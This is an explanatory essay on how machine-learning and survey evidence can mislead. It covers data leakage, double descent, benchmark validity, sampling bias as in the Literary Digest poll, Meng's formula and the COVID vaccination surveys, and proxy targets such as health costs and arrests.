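Leakage occurs when a model has information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which inflates its measured accuracy. A larger test set reduces error due to chance, but not this inflation. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage in three groups.

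Some researchers fail to keep training and test data apart. They may test on the training cases, leave duplicates in both sets, or use the whole dataset to decide which features to keep. Others include a feature that gives the answer away, as when a model for predicting high blood pressure used patients' prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. A third kind of error is to test on cases that differ from those the claim is about. One study of tissue images made a claim about new patients but had images of the same patients in both sets. Researchers predicting the future sometimes test on years that precede their training data.

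Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, which had found leakage affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These totals do not show what share of all papers have leakage, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. The shares within single reviews vary widely: 18 of 122 papers in one on neuroimaging, 53 of 100 in one on neuropsychiatry, and 156 of 171 in one on law. Most reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they probably missed cases. But Kapoor and Narayanan also count unrepresentative test sets as leakage, which earlier writers had not done. This adds little to the total, since only one of the 41 reviews, covering three papers, lists sampling bias alone.

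A paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion. To see how much the leakage matters, researchers have to correct it and rerun the analysis, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for civil war prediction. Political scientists had traditionally used logistic regression, a weighted sum of features converted into a probability, but several recent papers had reported that more complex models did far better. Of the 124 papers their search found, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their full code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were superior.

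In three of the four papers, the researchers made the error when they filled in missing values. Filling gaps in the training and test data together can pass information about the test cases into the training data. The fourth paper used features that were proxies for war itself. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three papers. In the other, their advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above one without it. According to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a post on Gelman's blog about an early presentation of the work, the corrected models also did not beat a baseline that predicts war wherever there was war the year before.

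Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any measure of uncertainty. Jordan made the same complaint about machine learning in general. One paper reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set in which only 11 civil wars began. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure, so the model might be excellent or not much better than guessing, which would score about 0.5. When an outcome is rare, even a test set with thousands of rows can give an imprecise estimate of how well a model predicts it.

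The reanalysis covers one small field, and complex models do better elsewhere. But all four faulty papers appeared in leading journals, and no reader could have found the errors from the text. The same problem occurs outside political science. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports the discovery of leakage in a 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* that already had over 600 citations. Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to answer 21 questions about how they separated their data and why each feature is legitimate. They concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Narayanan admits to several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

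### Models that fit everything and still predict well

Large neural networks with far more adjustable weights than training cases often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict new cases well. They are the best counter-evidence to the warning about tables with too many columns. The same networks can memorise pictures with randomly shuffled labels, so they are flexible enough to overfit. A model with that many weights can usually reproduce every outcome in its training data, including the noise, and older theory gives little reason to trust it. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) states a standard guarantee for weighted sums tested only on their training data. With ten features and 1,000 patients, it ensures only that the true error rate is at most 76 percentage points above the training error, at 95 per cent confidence, and with many more features it rules out nothing.

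A small calculation shows how this is possible. Take 1,000 patients, columns of independent random numbers, and an outcome that is also pure noise, so that the right weight for every column is zero. Fit a weighted sum by least squares, and if several sets of weights fit equally well, choose the one whose squares have the smallest total. The mistaken weights add the following average squared error on new patients, as a multiple of the unavoidable error:

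| Columns | Added error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 900 | 9 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 |

The error on new patients rises sharply as the number of columns approaches the number of patients, then falls again. At 1,000 columns, one for each patient, exactly one set of weights reproduces all the outcomes, and some of those weights may have to be very large. At 10,000 columns, infinitely many sets reproduce them, and the set with the smallest weights overall spreads chance patterns across so many columns that they barely affect the prediction for a new patient. When some columns are useful, the error usually falls at first as the model gains them, then rises to the peak and falls a second time, so researchers call the pattern double descent.

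Small weights can dilute a real pattern as well as noise. Overfitting is harmless, or "benign", when a few strong patterns carry most of the information about the outcome and a great many weak ones absorb the noise. Photographs and text seem to suit large models in this way, but a table of benefit claimants may not.

A perfect fit to the training data does not show whether a model is good or bad, and having more columns than rows in the data is not enough reason to dismiss a model. Researchers discovered that these models work when they tested them on held-out data, which makes the test more important. A model that spreads its weight over 10,000 columns also does not identify 10,000 real correlations. Jordan's argument holds for people who want to know which correlations are real, but it is much weaker against those who only want a prediction and have tested it properly.

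### The winter that did not come

Jordan also told Gomes that a "big-data winter" would arrive within two to five years, which meant some time between 2016 and 2019. He expected people to say then that the whole thing "came and went", and money for data analysis to become very hard to get. The phrase "big data" did fade, but investment in large-scale machine learning kept growing.

Research also continued to advance. The best reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and in 2024 two researchers shared in a Nobel Prize for a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Jordan had doubted that Google could usefully answer "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" and expected progress in answering questions to come one narrow subject at a time. Language models now answer questions on almost any subject, and AI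 systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Jordan had expected the underlying problems to take decades to solve, so his forecast was wrong about the research as well as the funding.

Benchmarks, public data sets with a fixed test and a ranking of models, drove much of this progress, although researchers reused the tests in ways that statisticians warn against. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes of benchmarks in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He argues that they worked because rankings carry over from one data set to another, even though scores do not. When researchers collected a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.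 Hardt adds that rankings are less reliable for language models, since a model trained on much of the internet may have seen material similar to the test.

Engineers deciding which design to develop further need only a ranking. A hospital or a court also needs to know how often the chosen model will be wrong, and the ImageNet result suggests that tests estimate this less reliably than they rank models.

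The successful tasks also had advantages that predictions about a person's future often lack. Language models have plenty of data because they learn from a large part of the text on the internet, whereas the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, had 4,242 families and 12,942 features. Mistakes in the successful tasks are also quick to find. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and anyone can see that a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, but a school that predicts which pupils will drop out may wait years to learn whether it was right. The correct label for a photograph of a cat will be the same next year, while the meaning of an arrest or a missed payment can change with police practice and the state of the economy. Finally, a person's record does not include the future events to be predicted, whereas a picture already shows the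 animal to be labelled.

These differences are a matter of degree. A bank has data on millions of card payments and soon hears from customers about fraud, and a hospital that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight can check its predictions by morning. A forecast of whether a defendant will commit a crime within two years has less in common with machine learning's successes in vision or mathematics than these predictions do. The record in those fields is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is accurate, and it needs its own test.

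### From a score to a claim about the world

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with intelligence tests, where the score is a fact but its meaning is open to dispute. They developed validity theory to set out what one must assume to get from a score to a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine learning. In their scheme a measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and bolder conclusions need more of them. They describe five kinds of inference, which would look like this for the hospital's heart-attack model:

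| Inference | What the hospital concludes | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will be wrong about as often on further patients from the same population | The test cases are independent of the model and of one another, come from that population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do about as well in other hospitals and by other measures of error | Performance is stable across these changes |
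| Conceptualisation | It predicts heart attacks, and not just entries in a file | The recorded outcome, the patients and the measure of error represent the real task |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | Researchers have tried varied models on enough data with the relevant features |
| Decision | Patients above a certain score should get a scan | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful side effects |

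The bound on the error rate helps only with the first row, and only if its assumptions hold. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find that the evidence supports claims about which models classify images better, but not claims about how often a model will be wrong in general. For example, about a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label, but the data set gives each only one. Freiesleben and Zezulka also insist that interpreting a score correctly does not by itself justify acting on it.

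The scheme's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and it provides no way to calculate how much a conclusion is weakened when a condition is only partly met. It is useful for showing where evidence is missing. For example, a developer who recommends a model for use in court after reporting 90 per cent accuracy on held-out data is drawing a conclusion from the last row with evidence only for the first.

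Even the first row can be hard to establish, because nobody can test directly whether the cases are independent draws from the right population. If a hospital splits its own file at random, the test set will tend to have the same gaps as the training set. If the file contains no one who never visits a clinic, for example, the model can pass its test even though neither set includes such people.

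## Large samples that misrepresent the population

A random sample can be wrong by chance. In an evenly divided country, a poll of 100 voters typically misses the true figure by about 5 percentage points, and a poll of 10,000 by about 0.5. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Sampling bias, which arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the population of interest, may not shrink at all as the sample grows. For example, doubling the number of records in a hospital's file still leaves out people who never visit a clinic.

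### The *Literary Digest* poll

The best-known example is the 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections. The magazine posted about 10 million ballot cards and got about 2.4 million back. History Matters, a history website, gives the final count as 1,293,669 for the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine forecast that Landon would win with 57 per cent of the vote. Roosevelt took 62.5 per cent of the votes cast for the two men, so the poll had understated his share by 19.6 points. With a random sample of that size, even an error of 0.1 points would have been unusual.

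Non-response appears to have caused more of the error in the *Literary Digest*'s 1936 poll than the mailing list, which textbooks usually blame. The magazine took most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and the usual explanation is that people with telephones and cars during the Depression were well off and voted Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, checked this against a Gallup poll from May 1937, in which interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they owned a car or a telephone, and whether they had received and returned a *Digest* card. After weighting the answers to match known totals, Lusinchi found that 54 per cent of voters with a car, a telephone or both had backed Roosevelt, as had 57 per cent of the people on the mailing list. But nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned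 their cards, compared with less than a fifth of Roosevelt's. By this estimate, the list caused 5.9 points of the error and non-response caused 13.7.

That split is uncertain because it relies on 764 people who remembered getting a card. Of these, 64 per cent said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24 per cent. An earlier analysis of the same Gallup poll, by the political scientist Peverill Squire, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. In both analyses, the magazine would have picked the right winner if everyone had replied. It might have done so even with the replies it received, because its cards also asked about the 1932 election. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, found that weighting the replies by those answers would have put Roosevelt ahead, though still with a large error.

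### Why a small bias can outweigh a large sample

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for errors of this kind. Let G be the attribute of interest. For example, G could be 1 for a person who supports a candidate and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for each person whose answer the survey records and 0 for everyone else. The average of R is f, the share of the population whose answers are recorded.

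The average of G among the recorded people equals the average of R × G over the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G gives the error:

error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. R is a yes/no attribute with a share of f, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this and writing σ for the standard deviation of G gives

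error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly whether a person's answer is recorded correlates with what the answer is. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

Suppose a survey records the answers of 1 per cent of American voters, about 2.3 million people, to a question that divides the country evenly, and that ρ is 0.005. The square root is 9.95 and σ is 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would typically have an error as large, so the effective sample size of the 2.3 million answers is about 400.

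A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.005 between answering a survey and supporting a candidate. This would happen if 1.05 per cent of one side's supporters answered and 0.95 per cent of the other's. Meng found a correlation of about this size for Donald Trump's voters in a large survey of the 2016 election. In a random sample from a population of N people, the correlation is typically about 1/√N, which for American voters is less than 0.0001. By Meng's formula, the *Digest* poll had a correlation of roughly −0.09 between returning a card and voting for Roosevelt, which made its two million cards about as informative as a random sample of six voters.

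The usual margin of error makes things worse, because it covers only sampling error. If the response rates stay in the ratio of 1.05 to 0.95, a poll of any size will be centred on 52.5 per cent when the truth is 50:

| Answers | Usual 95 per cent margin (points) | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 | 92% |
| 1,000 | ±3 | 65% |
| 10,000 | ±1 | 0.1% |
| 2,300,000 | ±0.06 | practically none |

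Meng sums this up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The bias is 2.5 points in every row, but the extra data remove the sampling error that would have made an analyst cautious.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's test on a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. Trump's voters were again underrepresented. The correlation between responding and voting for Trump was −0.0030 among confirmed voters, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's data for 2016. The 4,222 answers from Texas, counting people who did not vote, carried about as much information as 19 from a random sample. These figures describe the answers before final weighting, which forecasters cannot use because it relies on the election result. Chooi then corrected the 2024 answers with the average correlation from 2016, and the typical error in Trump's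 share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. The correction works only as long as the same kinds of people remain equally reluctant to answer, and two elections are little evidence that they will.

### Three surveys of vaccination

In early 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared each survey with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's official count of people vaccinated.

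| Survey | Usual number of answers | How it found people | Overestimate in May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to sampled households | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | Online panel recruited by post | 4 |

The official count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5 per cent, the Facebook survey was still off by at least 14 percentage points. The official figure fell within the smallest survey's margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey collected 250,000 responses a week, but its estimates were only about as accurate as those from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

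Both large surveys used weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education. People with no more than a high-school education make up 39 per cent of American adults but were 21 per cent of its sample after weighting. They were also less likely than others to be vaccinated. The lack of weighting by education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points.

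Weighting assumes that the people in a group who answer a survey resemble those who don't. Suppose half of a group is vaccinated, and 2 per cent of its vaccinated members answer but only 1 per cent of its unvaccinated members do. Two-thirds of the group's answers will then come from vaccinated people. Counting each of those answers twice gives the group more influence on the total but doesn't change that share.

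Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, considers it plausible that the surveys overestimated vaccination because people opposed to it did not want to answer questions about the pandemic, especially from the government. The response rate was about 7 per cent for the Census survey, and only about 1 per cent of invited Facebook users took part each day. Andridge estimated vaccination under a range of assumptions, from willingness to answer depending only on demographic traits such as age and education to its depending on vaccination itself. The resulting intervals were much wider than the surveys' own margins of error, but they contained the official figure in every wave and correctly indicated that the surveys were too high. The method requires only the survey answers and census figures, so the survey teams could have used it at the time, without the official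 count.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the standard adjustment for weighting accounts for the extra variability that uneven weights cause but ignores any bias that remains after weighting. The adjustment therefore would not have revealed such bias. The Census survey's margins of error included it and still missed the official figure in almost every wave.

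How a survey recruited people seems to have mattered more than how it weighted their responses. Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. It then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. Small surveys can be inaccurate too, and two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure.

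### What a biased survey can still measure

Reinhart and Tibshirani, statisticians who ran the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to an early version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had designed it to detect sudden rises in symptoms in particular cities and counties, not to measure a national level. Detecting such rises requires a great many responses every day, and it can work despite a bias if the bias changes slowly. *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*, the survey's own description, had acknowledged that smaller and more carefully constructed surveys would probably give more accurate estimates.

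The Facebook survey's defenders calculated how large a random sample would have been needed to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. The answer was nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. An early version of the critics' paper had said that the survey contained no more usable information than a random sample of 20, which was true for estimating the national vaccination rate but not for ranking the states.

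Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected to treating the data defect correlation as a general measure of data quality. If people falsely claim to be vaccinated, the calculation attributes the error to who answered. The correlation can also rise because vaccination becomes more common, even if people's willingness to answer doesn't change. Later results from India support the objection. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 84 per cent of the Facebook survey's respondents in India were men. Yet the correlation in India was about half the American one, 0.0040 against 0.0079 in the 2023 preprint by Yang and colleagues. The survey reached a much smaller share of the population in India, which makes the correlation smaller for a given degree of selectiveness.

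The two sides disagreed most directly about trends. Bradley and colleagues pointed out that the Facebook survey's error had grown from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey had exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. But the preprint found that the survey estimated the change from one week to the next as accurately as about 10,000 random answers would, compared with 15 for the level. The typical error was 0.7 points a week, which is small, but adds up to about 9 points over 13 weeks if the errors all go in the same direction. So the survey could measure weekly changes well and still misjudge the change over the whole spring. The gap in vaccination between men and women was also easier to estimate than the level, with the accuracy of about 2,000 random answers, because subtracting one group from another removes the bias they share.

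### When the data really include everyone

If the data cover the whole population, "N = All" is true and f is 1. The square root in Meng's formula is then zero, and so is the error, whatever the correlation. A national population register comes close to this for questions about residents, and a bank that wants to know how much its customers spent on their cards last month has a record of every payment.

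Some error remains even when a data set covers most of the population. If it includes half of all American voters, about 115 million people, and the correlation is 0.05, the error on an evenly divided question is again 2.5 points. An estimate from those 115 million records is as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 voters. If the correlation stays at 0.05, the error falls to 1.25 points when the data set covers 80 per cent of voters and 0.25 points when it covers 99 per cent.

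High coverage is still an advantage. Meng began with a question statisticians had asked one another, whether to trust a 1 per cent survey with a 60 per cent response rate or an administrative file covering 80 per cent of the population. The survey records 0.6 per cent of people, so the square root of the ratio of unrecorded to recorded people is about 12.9, against 0.5 for the file. The file is therefore more accurate unless its correlation between being recorded and the value being measured is more than about 26 times the survey's. If similar people are missing from both, the file is much more accurate. If the survey is close to random, the file could be less accurate, particularly if it covers half the population rather than 80 per cent.

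Whether a dataset covers "all" of a population also depends on which population is meant. Meng mentions American wage records that cover more than 90 per cent of the workforce but leave out every federal employer. These records may work well for estimating the average wage, but they contain no data on the pay of federal civil servants.

Harford's example was Street Bump, a smartphone app from the city of Boston. It used a phone's motion sensor to detect when a car hit a pothole and reported the location to the city. The data included every bump that phones with the app recorded, but not every pothole. Suppose two districts have 100 potholes each, and drivers with the app report 90 in the richer district and 30 in the poorer one, where fewer people own smartphones. If the city repairs only the reported potholes, it will do three-quarters of its repairs in the richer district, although the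 roads are equally bad. Boston had foreseen this problem and gave the app first to its own road inspectors, who drive in all parts of the city.

### People missing from the records

Records used to score people have similar gaps. Health records contain little about people who can't afford care or who get it elsewhere, and credit files contain little about people who pay in cash and have never borrowed. Police records overrepresent heavily patrolled districts. Courts learn whether defendants reoffend on bail only for those they release, a problem known as selective labels.

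Meng's formula is about averages, but a model that predicts from features can sometimes predict accurately even when its data are unrepresentative. If a hospital has records of too few old patients, but those patients are otherwise typical of old people, a model that uses age can still estimate old people's risk correctly, though less precisely. Its estimates will be wrong if people with the same recorded features have different risks and the records include them in the wrong proportions.

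For example, suppose 20,000 of a hospital's patients made one clinic visit last year. 19,000 of them live nearby and have a 1 per cent risk of a heart attack. The other 1,000 live far away, come only when they feel seriously ill, and have a 5 per cent risk. The hospital's records do not include distance. About 240 of the 20,000 will have a heart attack, so a model that uses only the number of visits will give each patient a risk of 1.2 per cent. This is correct on average, so comparing the predicted and actual totals will reveal no error. But the model predicts 12 heart attacks among the distant patients, and about 50 will occur. If the hospital offers scans to everyone whose predicted risk is above 2 per cent, none of the distant patients will get one.

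Recruiting ten times as many patients in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 1.2 per cent more precise. Recruiting more patients who live far away would raise the estimate for everyone, including people nearby, whose risk it already overstates. Adding a column for distance to the data would solve the problem, because 1,000 patients are enough to show that the distant group's risk is several times higher.

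Survey error can also differ between countries. In India, where about 40 per cent of adults used Facebook, against 87 per cent in the United States, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, according to Yang and colleagues. A telephone survey about a tenth of its size was 14 points too high. The American Facebook survey's error was 17 points. Because it had about ten times as many respondents as the Indian one, weighting the two errors by number of respondents gives an average of about 19 points, which obscures the much larger error in India.

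A developer can look for such differences by measuring a model's errors separately for each group, but measuring a small group's error rate accurately takes a large test set. If 5 per cent of patients live far away, a random test set of 200 will include about ten of them. By the bound used earlier for held-out data, an error rate measured on ten people may be off by 43 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 would include about 500 distant patients, which reduces the margin to 6 points.

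The hospital has to find some of the people missing from its records to measure the model's errors for them. If it drew 400 people at random from the whole district and followed nearly all of them for a year, it could estimate the model's overall error rate there to within about 5 percentage points, no matter how many people its records leave out.

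## When the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

A hospital that follows 400 people for a year will count only the heart attacks that a doctor diagnoses. If someone has a mild one and stays at home, the hospital will record that they had none. Careful sampling doesn't prevent this error, because it lies in the recorded outcome rather than in the choice of people.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes this problem in terms borrowed from the social sciences. A construct is something that people want to know about but cannot observe directly, such as medical need, risk of reoffending or a teacher's effectiveness. They measure a proxy instead, such as medical bills, arrests or pupils' test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which the measurements capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that showing it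 takes several kinds of evidence, including whether the measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct and whether it agrees with other validated measures. Two risk scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree even though both miss crimes that lead to no arrest, so their agreement is little evidence that either is valid.

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a model that inferred teaching quality from test scores and gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure that unstable can't be valid for one teacher in one year. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, though, since a bathroom scale that always adds three kilograms is consistent but wrong.

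This error can occur even when the data cover everyone and there is no sampling bias. A hospital with every resident's medical bills would know exactly how much the district spends on care but could still be wrong about who is ill. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the error, because those cases also record spending instead of illness.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compared what eight influential systems are meant to predict with what their developers trained them to predict. These are five of them:

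| System and decision | Construct | Target |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: whether to release a defendant before trial | Pretrial risk | New arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool: whether to investigate a family | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement, or several referrals, within two years |
| Navigate: whether to offer a student help | Dropping out | Varies by school, for example enrolment until the next autumn |
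| Facebook's suicide prediction: whether to request a welfare check | Suicide risk | Whether someone judged the user to be at high risk |
| ImpactPro: whether to give a patient extra care | Medical risk | Health-care costs |

Some of these targets are decisions. A model that predicts foster care placements perfectly will also reproduce the agency's mistakes about which children to remove.

### A health programme that predicted cost

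The best-documented case is the last one in the table. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), could examine one closely because they had its inputs, its predictions, its target and the patients' later health.

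The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at the same scores. At the 97th percentile, the Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and the White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that the Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

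The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. They concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

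The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure comes from a simulation, which replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. It used the patients' actual health in the year the tool was predicting, which no model could have known in advance. To find out what a different target would achieve in practice, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models and tested them on held-out patients. The results for the 3 per cent with the highest scores were:

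| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients, and the group also had more of the illness the programme is meant to manage. The doctors who reviewed the scores had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores.

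The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined cost with health reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This target is also a proxy, because a chronic condition is recorded only after a diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably still understates their illness.

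Later work on the same case suggests that a model with a poor target may do better with less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the original team's synthetic version of the data to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographic traits. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients. The extra features had improved predictions of spending but worsened predictions of illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data.

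Some very large systems still predict cost. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, predicts spending to set its payments to private plans, which total more than $450 billion a year. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that predictions based on past spending can perpetuate unequal access to care. Spending is a more natural target here than in the hospital programme, because the plans have to pay the bills. But a formula that predicts low spending for a group because it used to get too little care also gives plans too little money to treat that group properly.

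### Arrest as a measure of crime

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show whom the police arrested. In an invented example, two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 residents, and in each district the same 2,000 people offend in every two-year period. In each period, police arrest half of the offenders in North and a quarter of those in South. They never arrest an innocent person, and everyone they arrest is released before the next period. A model uses a person's district and whether police arrested that person in the previous period to predict whether police will arrest them in the current one.

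| Group | People | Score: chance of arrest in the next period | Share who offend in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, earlier arrest | 1,000 | 50% | 100% |
| South, earlier arrest | 500 | 25% | 100% |
| North, no earlier arrest | 9,000 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| South, no earlier arrest | 9,500 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The average score is 10 per cent in North and 5 per cent in South, although residents of the two districts offend equally often. A test against the recorded data would find nothing wrong, because the model is perfectly calibrated for arrests in both districts. Police go on to arrest half of the people with a score of 50 per cent, a quarter of those with 25 per cent, and so on. Among people without an earlier arrest, the model gives lower scores in South even though they are more likely to be offenders there. Police in South miss more offenders, which leaves more of them with clean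 records.

If the developer removes the district from the model, everyone with an earlier arrest scores 42 per cent and everyone else 4.7 per cent. The model's AUC for arrest falls from 0.71 to 0.68, but its AUC for offending rises from 0.66 to 0.69. Removing the district solves only part of the problem, because North still has twice as many people with the high score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In a model that gives a feature a fixed weight, leaving the feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They applied this result to data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in an American county. The data didn't record who actually offended, so they simulated it. Whether leaving out location helped depended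 on their assumptions about crime in heavily policed areas, which a developer can't check using the arrest data.

Racial differences in the risk of arrest can run in opposite directions for different offences. Ample evidence shows that Black Americans face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Researchers have therefore often preferred to use arrests for violent crime, where the police have less discretion and the racial mix of arrests roughly matches what victims report. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this measure on police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the incidents with a White offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery, at 36 against 19 per cent,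 and small for rape and murder.

Most of the difference came from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates were similar for Black and White offenders. But Memphis had 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with White offenders. A statewide score trained on new arrests would therefore tend to understate the risk of violence from people in Memphis. It would also understate the risk from sex offenders, since only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest.

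Fogliato and colleagues caution that some of the variation may reflect how police agencies record incidents. They also explain that such data cannot provide a correction, because victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019 and the records do not identify offenders, so nobody can use them to count one person's unpunished offences. Arrests are a biased sample of crimes, as Fogliato and colleagues say. In the data for a model that scores people, each row is a person, and the same bias appears as a wrong entry in the target column, which holds the outcome the model learns to predict.

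### Outcomes that nobody can observe

With selective labels, the target may be a good measure, but many of its values are missing. Bail outcomes, for example, are known only for released defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this problem is common wherever an organisation screens people in or out. An employer, for instance, learns how well people work only if it hires them.

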